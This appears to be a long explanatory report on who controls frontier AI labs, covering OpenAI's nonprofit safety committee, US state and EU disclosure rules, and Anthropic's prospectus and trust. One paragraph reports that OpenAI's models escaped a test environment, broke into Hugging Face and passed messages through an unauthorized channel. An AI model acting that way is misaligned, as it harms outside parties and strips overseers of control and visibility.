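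When OpenAI planned to restructure, it first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and financial advisers, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they intervened, OpenAI said it would keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025, they agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for a series of commitments from OpenAI.

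OpenAI wanted to restructure because its old form made it hard to raise money, and the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They would probably have achieved less with only a right to ask questions.

### What the 2025 agreements made public

The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the commitments in a public six-page memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. While the nonprofit holds its special Class N shares, only its board can appoint the commercial company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The commercial company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or, with some exceptions, create shares that vote on directors.

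Both officials describe the nonprofit's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. One of the exceptions also allows the company to issue more shares of another class, Class B, which suggests that those shares have some vote on directors. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director whom the nonprofit wants to keep. The company's charter should show whether they can.

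The agreement also covers the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the commercial company but may attend all its board meetings and must receive everything its directors receive. This access gives the committee a better chance of learning about a model in time to halt its release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

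OpenAI promised the California attorney general more information than it promised the public.

| Matter | What the public can read | What OpenAI owes only to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | The nonprofit's rights, as summarized in the agreement | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to weaken them |
| Safety committee | Its power to require safeguards or halt a release | The contract that gives it "an effective approval right", and notice of material changes to its authority |
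| How the company is doing | A report at least once a year on progress toward the mission | Quarterly meetings with senior staff, and twice-yearly meetings with nonprofit directors |

OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, as the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out. The committee can halt a release, but outsiders can't tell whether it must also approve a large training run or the use of an unreleased model inside the company. The unpublished contract could answer that question.

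### Has the safety committee used its power?

When the attorneys general announced the deal, people disagreed about how much it would matter. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

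At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which considers the restructuring a loss for the public, found this encouraging but noted that his testimony left unclear when and why the committee had acted.

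The testimony is a partial answer to Weissman. But both delays may have come before the 2025 agreement, and a request that management accepts doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive refused one. By September 2026, OpenAI had also given no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. Aghion and Tirole's model of authority predicts that people who can overrule a proposal but don't understand it will often let it through.

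In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had been passing messages through an unauthorized channel since May. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. California's attorney general can ask about that at a quarterly meeting, but the answer may never become public.

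Outsiders can check at least one commitment for themselves. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like Kolter, sat only on the nonprofit's board. By September it had added two people to both boards but had not named a second nonprofit-only director.

### Labs with no nonprofit behind them

The attorneys general would not have similar power over a lab that had always been a for-profit company, because it would have no charitable assets to protect. The term "public benefit corporation" can mislead because it means a type of nonprofit in California's charity law, while Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are for-profit companies with the same label.

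A for-profit public benefit corporation in Delaware must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its stated benefit, but it doesn't have to publish the report. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to consider the public's interests, even if the company names humanity as its beneficiary. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares.

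An attorney general can still investigate a for-profit lab for fraud or for deceiving consumers, but this gives much less oversight than quarterly meetings with its executives and advance notice of a change in control. Founders who want to avoid that closer supervision can start a company instead of a charity, as the founders of Anthropic, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab did.

### What AI laws require labs to say about governance

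California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws with similar wording, and all three put their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European Union relies on a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act.

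| Rules | Who must describe their governance | What they must describe | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Internal governance practices, and how risk reviews feed into release decisions | The public, with redactions |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same, plus major owners | The public sees the framework; the state sees the owners |
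| Illinois, SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Internal governance, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The public sees the framework; separate rules cover publishing audit results |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking the risks | The EU's AI Office sees everything; the public may get a summary |

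The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including "internal governance practices" and how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

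A lab has to explain that it has certain assessments available when it makes the decision, but it doesn't have to identify who decides. A single vague paragraph like the one in xAI's framework could plausibly be enough to meet this requirement.

The penalties may encourage developers to write vague frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A company that commits to having both its chief executive and a safety officer approve each release breaks the law if it misses one approval because that person is on holiday, whereas a commitment to have "appropriate leaders" review each release is hard to break.

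OpenAI's documents are consistent with this worry. Not For Private Gain compared the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. The voluntary document makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient, but the legal one leaves that role out. OpenAI might have had other reasons for writing a shorter document.

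New York's framework requirements, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), are almost the same as California's. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted text for five years. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

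New York and California learn more than they publish. Large developers must send them summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, by default every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. Both states exempt all these reports from their public records laws, and New York's yearly account of incidents, which starts in 2028, will be anonymous and aggregated. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, so more officials would see them but the public would not.

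The EU code, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring labs to say who makes decisions. Signatories must say who oversees the management of systemic risks (the code suggests a board committee), who manages each risk, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives independent assurance that it is adequate. They must send the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

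The code may explain some odd phrases in xAI's framework. xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter, which uses the idea of risk "ownership" and has almost the same wording as xAI's framework about going ahead only if systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". If xAI has followed the code fully, officials in Brussels know who its "risk owners" are, although its website doesn't name them.

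### Will New York publish who owns a lab?

Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large, privately held developer must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A developer with a publicly traded parent has to name only holders of 50% or more, presumably because federal filings already cover smaller holders. Developers must renew this disclosure every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

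It is unclear whether the public will see the owners' names. The state must publish a list of developers that have filed, without their contact details. Legislators would hardly have needed to exclude contact details from a list of company names, so they may have expected the list to contain more, perhaps including the owners. But they may have added the exclusion only as a precaution.

Someone could also request the ownership statements under New York's public records law, which makes state records available unless an exemption applies. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use, but the New York State Senate's text of the act has no exemption for ownership statements. A lab could still argue that its list of investors is confidential business information, which the records law protects if disclosure would seriously harm a company's competitive position.

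Nobody can test this yet. New York opened its registration portal, which requires a login, on November 10, 2026, and had named no registrants two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers must register by January 1, 2027.

Even a published list would be a poor guide to who controls a lab. The statute requires the names of 5% holders, but not the size of their stakes or their votes. OpenAI's list would include the nonprofit but might not show that the nonprofit appoints every director. The list for the imaginary lab Birch could name all three founders without revealing that the co-founders had secretly promised their votes to the chief executive.

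The state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. If a company fails to submit a required document, the attorney general can seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation.

New York is also trying to restore federal ownership reporting. Its attorney general and 20 others sued in October 2026 over the Treasury's exemption for domestic companies, according to *New York joins lawsuit challenging federal company ownership disclosure rollback* (2026). A win would mostly help investigators and tax officials, not the public.

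### A rich lab with little revenue

Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a well-funded lab can fall outside most of these rules. Suppose a lab raises $6 billion in 2026, trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has $50 million in revenue from a few early customers. Under New York law, it would be a frontier developer in 2027 but not a large frontier developer.

When it releases a model, the lab must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't have to have a framework, describe its governance or tell the state who owns it. California's law has the same revenue test, and in Illinois the audit duty also starts above $500 million.

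If the lab's revenue then rises to $4 billion in 2027, the heavier duties don't apply until January 2028, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A lab could sell one of the world's most capable models for most of a year before having to describe who oversees it.

The revenue of affiliates counts too, so a small lab can be a large developer if a large company controls it. A minority investor is an affiliate only if it has control, so a small lab doesn't become a large developer just because a chip maker or cloud company has bought some of its shares.

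The EU has no revenue test and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. But the duties apply only to companies that put models on the European market. Safe Superintelligence, which launched planning to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything else, could avoid both the American and European governance rules as long as it sold nothing.

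A revenue test works badly for AI labs because they can raise and spend billions before they have many customers. Legislators still had a reason to use one, since a start-up with little income may struggle to pay for compliance.

### Outside auditors

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins (2026) describe this requirement as a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. The audits and the duty to have a framework both start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

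An auditor with good access could check what outsiders can't, such as whether the person a framework names really approved each release. But the Illinois audit tests compliance, so if a framework names no one, a company could pass without the auditor having to find out who decides.

Some companies have promised audits sooner. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. They are carrying out a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the standards are.

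OpenAI is the only private lab among the six, so the accord won't reveal anything about Thinking Machines Lab or Safe Superintelligence. Outsiders will learn little even about OpenAI unless the auditor can publish its findings without the company's permission.

### Protection for employees who report a danger

The California law also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its response, and it must normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, so directors could hear about a problem that the chief executive would rather keep from them.

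The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, would probably have qualified, but Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, might not have. Other California laws protect any employee who reports illegal conduct to the authorities.

The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and its attorney general will publish only anonymous, aggregated information about them. Outsiders may never learn what an employee reported unless the state takes the company to court.

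Illinois will have its own confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections from 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there rely on the state's general employment law.

### What a competition regulator learned about three partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Being privately held doesn't exempt a lab from such an order.

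The FTC's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025. They found that the cloud companies had received substantial equity and some rights to revenue, consultation and control. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing services.

The staff described many of these terms only in aggregate or without names, because the law protects confidential business information. A reader could learn that at least one cloud company had a certain right over a lab, but often not which company or lab. This makes control harder to study, because a right to be consulted means something different at OpenAI, where a nonprofit appoints the directors, than at a lab where the investor also has a board seat.

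Britain's competition authority was more specific than the FTC, disclosing Google's right to consult with Anthropic's managers, because it had to explain a ruling on one named partnership while the FTC was studying a market. For an outsider interested in one lab, merger decisions are therefore the better place to start, although neither authority was investigating safety.

### Should the law make private labs publish who controls them?

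Before AI labs became prominent, legal scholars were debating a broader version of this question, out of concern about "unicorns", private start-ups valued at more than $1 billion. *"Publicness" in Contemporary Securities Regulation after the JOBS Act* (Langevoort and Thompson, 2013) argued that people demand openness from large companies partly because of the companies' effect on society, not only because investors need it. *Regulating Unicorns* (Fan, 2016) proposed that unicorns disclose more. *Not Everything Is About Investors* (Lipton, 2020) pointed out that the public had long relied on filings meant for investors, and called for disclosure designed for everyone else.

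Applied to AI labs, their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A large lab's decisions can seriously harm people who own no shares in it and never agreed to the risk.
2. Those people have a fair claim to know who can make such decisions and who can stop them.
3. Securities law doesn't meet that claim, because it exempts private companies on the ground that their investors can look after themselves.
4. Other sources don't reliably meet it either.
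5. Publishing a short account of who controls a lab would do more good than harm.
6. So the law should require large private labs to publish one.

Three state legislatures have in effect accepted the first premise by passing laws on catastrophic risk. The third premise is a description of how the exemptions work. There is good evidence for the fourth premise. xAI's change of legal status went unreported for 15 months, and nobody outside Thinking Machines Lab seems to have confirmed Mira Murati's board vote.

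The second premise is more doubtful. People who live near an American chemical plant can look up which toxic substances it releases, but they have no general right to know how its owners share voting power. They may not need one, because a regulator limits what the plant can release. No American regulator has to approve a new AI model. As long as labs decide for themselves whether to release a model, it matters more who inside them has the final say.

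In *Unicorniphobia*, Platt (2023) is skeptical of special rules for unicorns and doubts that making them more like listed companies would prevent the harms that critics blame on them. Listed companies also cause plenty of harm. This is a good reply to anyone who expects disclosure to make labs safe, but the argument above requires only that disclosure let employees, journalists and legislators know whom to question and notice when a check disappears.

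Opponents can also attack the fifth premise on grounds of cost, since a lab would need lawyers to prepare the account and keep it current. Even if this work cost $200,000 a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Britain already requires even tiny companies to name the people who control them. The effect on bargaining is harder to measure. An investor who has won a veto may not want the next investor to know that the lab grants vetoes.

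Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold test results or training methods than to hide who elects the directors. Listed competitors disclose their voting rights and remain competitive. Some contracts combine control rights, such as a veto, with sensitive terms, such as the price of computing power, but a lab could redact the price and disclose the veto. Naming the person who approves releases might expose them to threats or bribes, but a lab could give the job title instead.

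The **boilerplate** objection is stronger, because current laws already show the problem. Asked to describe its "internal governance practices", a lab can write a page that tells readers nothing. Narrow questions would be harder to evade:

- Who appoints each director, and who can remove them?
- Does any director have more than one vote?
- Who must approve the release of a new model, and who can block it?
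- Does any unpublished agreement change these answers?

Birch would have to answer yes to the last question. Alder, which is identical except that it has no secret voting agreement, would answer no, so outsiders could tell them apart. A company could lie, but a false answer to a plain question is easier to prosecute than a vague paragraph. The answers would still not cover effective authority, such as whether staff would walk out if the board dismissed the chief executive.

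The remaining objection is that telling the regulator is enough. Officials, unlike most readers, can act on what they learn, and a lab may be franker in private. For example, Anthropic gave METR a private risk report that conveyed the company's uncertainty about AI-accelerated research better than the public version did. Publication could make the public less safe if it led labs to write less down or consult fewer lawyers before speaking to officials.

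But secrecy also protects the regulator from scrutiny. Suppose California's attorney general learns at a quarterly meeting that OpenAI's safety committee has no staff, and does nothing. Voters can't object, because they don't know that the committee has no staff or that the attorney general found out. Officials also change jobs and priorities, and an office that supervises thousands of charities may have few people who understand AI.

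People can overlook a filing even when it is public, as happened with xAI's in Nevada. A short, standard form that labs had to update whenever an answer changed would be easier to monitor than a charter, especially if the state posted every version in one place.

On balance, there is a strong case for publishing answers to a few factual questions, such as who appoints a lab's directors, but not for publishing everything a regulator sees. A regulator may need the lab's security plans and raw test results, which are much more sensitive because a stranger could misuse them.

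New York could try this without passing another law. The office that runs its register can decide what information developers must submit, and the New York State Senate's text lets it consider further publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The office could add the four questions to its form and post the answers. For now, OpenAI is the only private lab whose revenue is clearly large enough that it would have to complete the form.

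## Anthropic's prospectus as a test of what outsiders had inferred

Outsiders can seldom check what they believe about a private lab, because the documents they would need are private too. Anthropic became an exception on October 26, 2026, when it published a prospectus that described its governance, with many of the underlying contracts attached. For three years before that, people with no access to the company had bought copies of its charter, read its announcements and disagreed about who controlled it.

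A prospectus deserves more trust than a blog post because investors can sue over it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that managed the sale for damages if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that readers needed. The company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to describe its votes and board seats accurately, but less reason to explain who reviews a model for danger.

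### The Trust as Anthropic presented it in 2023

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who would have no financial interest in the company and would bring experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic expected to face decisions with consequences far beyond its own business, and wanted its directors to have a reason to weigh the public's interests against shareholders' when making them. It created Class T shares for the Trust when it closed its Series C funding round, so that the trustees could elect some of the directors and eventually most of them.

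The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the AI law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

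The lawyers who worked on the Trust called it "a kind of modest experiment" in their article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They presented the shareholders' power to change it by supermajority as a safeguard, because nobody knew in 2023 whether the Trust would work and shareholders needed a way to repair it. They explained that the required supermajority would grow because Anthropic would need to be more firmly committed to the Trust as its models became more powerful.

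Zach Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that the same power might leave the Trust powerless. He noted that Anthropic sometimes called the Trust an experiment but mostly cited it as a reason to believe the company could put safety ahead of profit.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

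| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called the Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
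| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic kept all five classes in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed the day before it priced its shares.

The founders vote the Class F share by majority. Any four of the seven can therefore win an ordinary shareholder vote, even if the other three and every public investor oppose them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. That puts the total near 17 billion shares and the founders' combined stake at about 10%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with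 roughly 2% of Anthropic but still 50.1% of the votes.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the votes of the Class F share split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so each Class A vote counts for about twice as much as usual. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three, while Class A shareholders vote 60% to 40% for a proposal. The Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

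*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies. Nobody could have learned about these proxies from the charter. Those votes hardly matter while the founders agree, but if the founders deadlocked and the charities held Class A shares, he would have more influence over the result than his own shares gave him.

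The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Reuters, which saw an earlier copy of the prospectus, reported that the founders' successors count too (reprinted in Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, 2026). If they do, the share could outlast the founders. The Class T share has no expiry date.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic through the Class F share, and that the Trust will run it once enough of them leave. This may overstate the power of the Class F share, which elects three of the seven directors, while the full board appoints the chief executive. The founders run Anthropic today mainly because they hold senior jobs there, and a board majority chosen by the Trust could remove them from those jobs.

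Anthropic also describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq uses that label for companies in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and exempts them from some requirements about independent directors. The founders do not choose most of Anthropic's board, though an outsider who knew only the label would probably assume they do.

### Who can change or end the Trust

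Anthropic published the trust agreement as one of the prospectus's 33 exhibits. Among the others, Rijo lists the bylaws, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and an agreement about the founders' arrangement. Earlier readers of the charter had been eager to see the trust agreement and the investors' rights agreement. The published versions may differ from those in force when these readers studied the charter, because the company was rewriting its rules for the listing.

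Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That gives the Class E shares a purpose, since employees otherwise have no special votes. It also means the founders can't overrule the Trust on their own, despite their 50.1%.

His list of main findings doesn't include the majority that each group would need. Those figures are in the trust agreement and the new charter. The thresholds in the 2024 charter, such as 75% and 85%, are no longer reliable, because some of them applied to separate groups of preferred shares, which companies normally convert into common shares when they list.

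Outside investors have lost influence over the Trust. In June, Fortune (2026) covered an academic paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. One difference was a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors terminate the Trust. Since the listing, public investors have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they can't win an ordinary shareholder vote if the founders oppose them.

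The Trust may be safer from investors who care only about returns. Founders and employees know more about the company's models than a fund manager who recently bought shares. Employees also lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so a rival lab can't gain votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

But founders and employees also have a lot of money in Anthropic, and the employees work for the founders. If the trustees used their directors to stop a profitable release, the people whose plans they had upset would be among those able to overrule them. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's staff could do the same in a similar dispute, and they could vote as well as resign.

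### What leaked before the filing

Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook, which sells data on private firms, did not know whether Dario and Daniela Amodei would have founder control or whether the Trust would keep its status. Its report *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) treated both questions as "binary unknowns". PitchBook scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but thought the prospectus could move the score anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5.

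An outsider relying only on the charter would have had some reason to expect no founder control, because Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people who said that was about to change. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* added that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the plan, and that the seven founders would together control most shareholder votes. On September 28, four weeks before the public filing, Reuters published the 50.1% figure and the rules for electing directors.

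These reports were right. They concerned a plan that was close to final, and Anthropic had to explain it to shareholders to get their approval, so many people could have described it to a reporter. The report on Mira Murati's board vote at Thinking Machines Lab described an earlier stage of a negotiation. The Information was right about Anthropic, which makes its report on Murati slightly more credible, but its sources for the two reports were probably different people.

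PitchBook was right to leave its two questions open. But founder control turned out to be partial, since the founders gained control of general shareholder votes while the Trust kept its right to a board majority. PitchBook also named only the two Amodeis, who can't direct the Class F share without at least two other founders.

### A majority that lasted 38 days

The Trust could elect a majority of the board from November 2024. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had done so, with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joining the board. Jay Kreps, another director elected by the Trust, stepped down on May 22, which left three directors from the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The Trust had still not filled his seat when loops described the board on October 7, so it had held a majority for 38 days of the 23 months in which it was entitled to one.

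Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in an online discussion in mid-2026 whether the Trust was electing a majority as promised, and answered "Kinda." He had seen no timeline for replacing Kreps and found it strange that Anthropic still described the Trust's majority as yet to come. A comment by loops said that the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

Outsiders also disagreed about which directors Anthropic had counted toward the Trust's majority in April. Anthropic had announced that the Trust appointed Kreps and Reed Hastings, but it did not say this about Chris Liddell when he joined the board in February. Kingston first concluded that the Trust must have appointed Liddell too. Stein-Perlman then suggested that Anthropic had more likely counted Daniela Amodei, its president. That was a reasonable guess, because the 2025 charter gave common shareholders only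 one seat and both Amodeis sat on the board. If it was right, the Trust's majority depended on one of the company's founders.

The prospectus puts Daniela Amodei among the directors whom shareholders elect after the listing. This fits loops' view that Liddell was the Trust's choice, but the listing changed how shareholders fill their seats, so the prospectus doesn't prove how Anthropic counted its directors in April.

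The vacancy has several possible explanations. Suitable directors may be hard to find, and loops presumed that Kreps had left over a conflict of interest. The Trust was also short of trustees. Kingston counted only three, and a fourth, Christopher Stubbs, joined shortly before the filing, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Or the trustees may have been content with the board as it was.

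Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' new voting rights while the Trust had no board majority. The trustees could have filled the open seat, and they may have supported the change, so the timing is not evidence that anyone pushed them aside. Still, an outsider who knew only that the Trust could elect most of the board would have misjudged who sat on it at the time.

### The scorecard

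Outsiders can now compare several of these claims with the prospectus. They can also check two claims from a Wall Street Journal article published four days before the filing, which Bilanz ran in translation as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). According to the Journal, the Trust could block important decisions, and its rules were undisclosed.

| Claim | Who made it, and when | Basis | What the prospectus showed |
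|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders could override the Trust | AI Lab Watch, by June 2024 | Anthropic's own account of 2023 | **Right**, but the power now belongs to founders and employees acting together |
| Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked | AI Lab Watch, by June 2024 | No public example | **Unresolved.** The Trust's powers are public, but that doesn't show how they would work in a dispute |
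| An investor supermajority could end the Trust | Paper covered by Fortune, June 2026 | The structure before the listing | **Probably right when made**, then overtaken |
| Whether founders would have control was unknown | PitchBook, second quarter of 2026 | Lack of disclosure | **Right** to leave open; the founders got 50.1% of general votes |
| Shareholders might have changed the size of the Trust | Kingston, mid-2026, as a question | Only three trustees in office | **Wrong.** It still had five seats |
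| Founders would get extra votes | The Information, August 2026 | Two unnamed people | **Right** |
| Seven founders would control most shareholder votes together | The Information, September 2026 | Unnamed people familiar with the plan | **Right** |
| Any override must be in the trust agreement | loops, October 7, 2026 | No such power in the charter | **Unresolved.** Employees vote through a new share class, so part of the current override is probably in the charter |
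| The Trust could block important decisions | The Wall Street Journal, in Bilanz, October 22, 2026 | The newspaper's reporting | **Unresolved.** It can act through its directors, but doesn't manage the company |
| The Trust's rules were undisclosed | The Wall Street Journal, in Bilanz, October 22, 2026 | The agreement was private | **Right when made**, then overtaken within four days |

The only clear error came from counting trustees. Kingston saw that their number had fallen from five to three and wondered whether shareholders had shrunk the Trust, but outsiders can't tell whether a seat is vacant or has been abolished. The puzzle over Daniela Amodei arose in a similar way, when outsiders tried to infer a rule from a list of directors.

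More of the claims had gone out of date than had been wrong from the start. For example, loops' account of the board included a seat elected by preferred shareholders, but after the listing, holders of Class F and Class A shares elect all three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. loops had expected another amendment just before the listing and warned readers about it. Anyone who repeated the outdated claims in late November without checking would still have been misinformed.

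The exhibits also raise doubts about the June estimates that put Amazon's percentage stake in the mid-to-high teens. Rijo reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. The estimates may have been too high, Amazon's percentage may have fallen as Anthropic sold new shares, or the cap may exclude some of Amazon's holdings. The difference matters little for control because Amazon's Class N shares have no votes.

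The scorecard somewhat overstates how much outsiders could infer, because the most accurate predictions came from reporters whose sources had seen or heard about an existing plan. The claims from before August were a harder test, and none of them anticipated a founders' share worth 50.1% or a vote for employees. Reading the old charter more carefully would not have helped, since Anthropic had not yet created either share class.

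### Who could stop a dangerous release

When Anthropic (2026) appointed the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke as a trustee in July, it described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic denied in its prospectus that the trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible, since the trustees can still influence the company through their advice and their choice of directors, but a reader of the July announcement could easily have thought that the trustees approve models.

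The prospectus left unclear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, but the share classes suggest how a dispute might go. Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve Anthropic's risk reports, want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees can't order a halt, but they can ask the four directors they elected to vote for a halt, and replace them if they refuse. The founders can't use the Class F share to stop this, because it has no vote on those four seats. To overrule the Trust, the founders would need the employees' support, which would take time to organize.

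Judging by who elects whom, the Trust therefore seems to have the advantage in a short dispute, and the founders and employees in a long one. This inference could be wrong in practice. The trustees normally receive a risk report only after the two executives have approved it, so they might object too late. With one of the Trust's seats empty, the chief executive's tie-breaking vote could decide the dispute, if Anthropic kept that rule after the listing. Directors also owe their duties to the company, so they may refuse to follow the trustees' wishes.

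The trustees might not recognize a dangerous model, either. They include Bernanke, Stubbs (a physicist who advises the government on national security), and the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can hire or consult experts, but if they rely mostly on the company's staff to explain a model's risks, they are less likely to object to its release.

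Some of Anthropic's contracts could make it costly to delay releasing a model. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets. If holding back a model for three months would make the company miss a target, directors who wanted to wait would risk losing some of that money. Outsiders know this pressure may exist but can't tell how close Anthropic is to facing it.

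According to Reuters, Anthropic gave examples of its restraint in the prospectus. It had limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had chosen not to build image and video generators. Outsiders can tell from these choices that the company sometimes gives up revenue, but not who made the choices or whether anyone had to overrule the chief executive.

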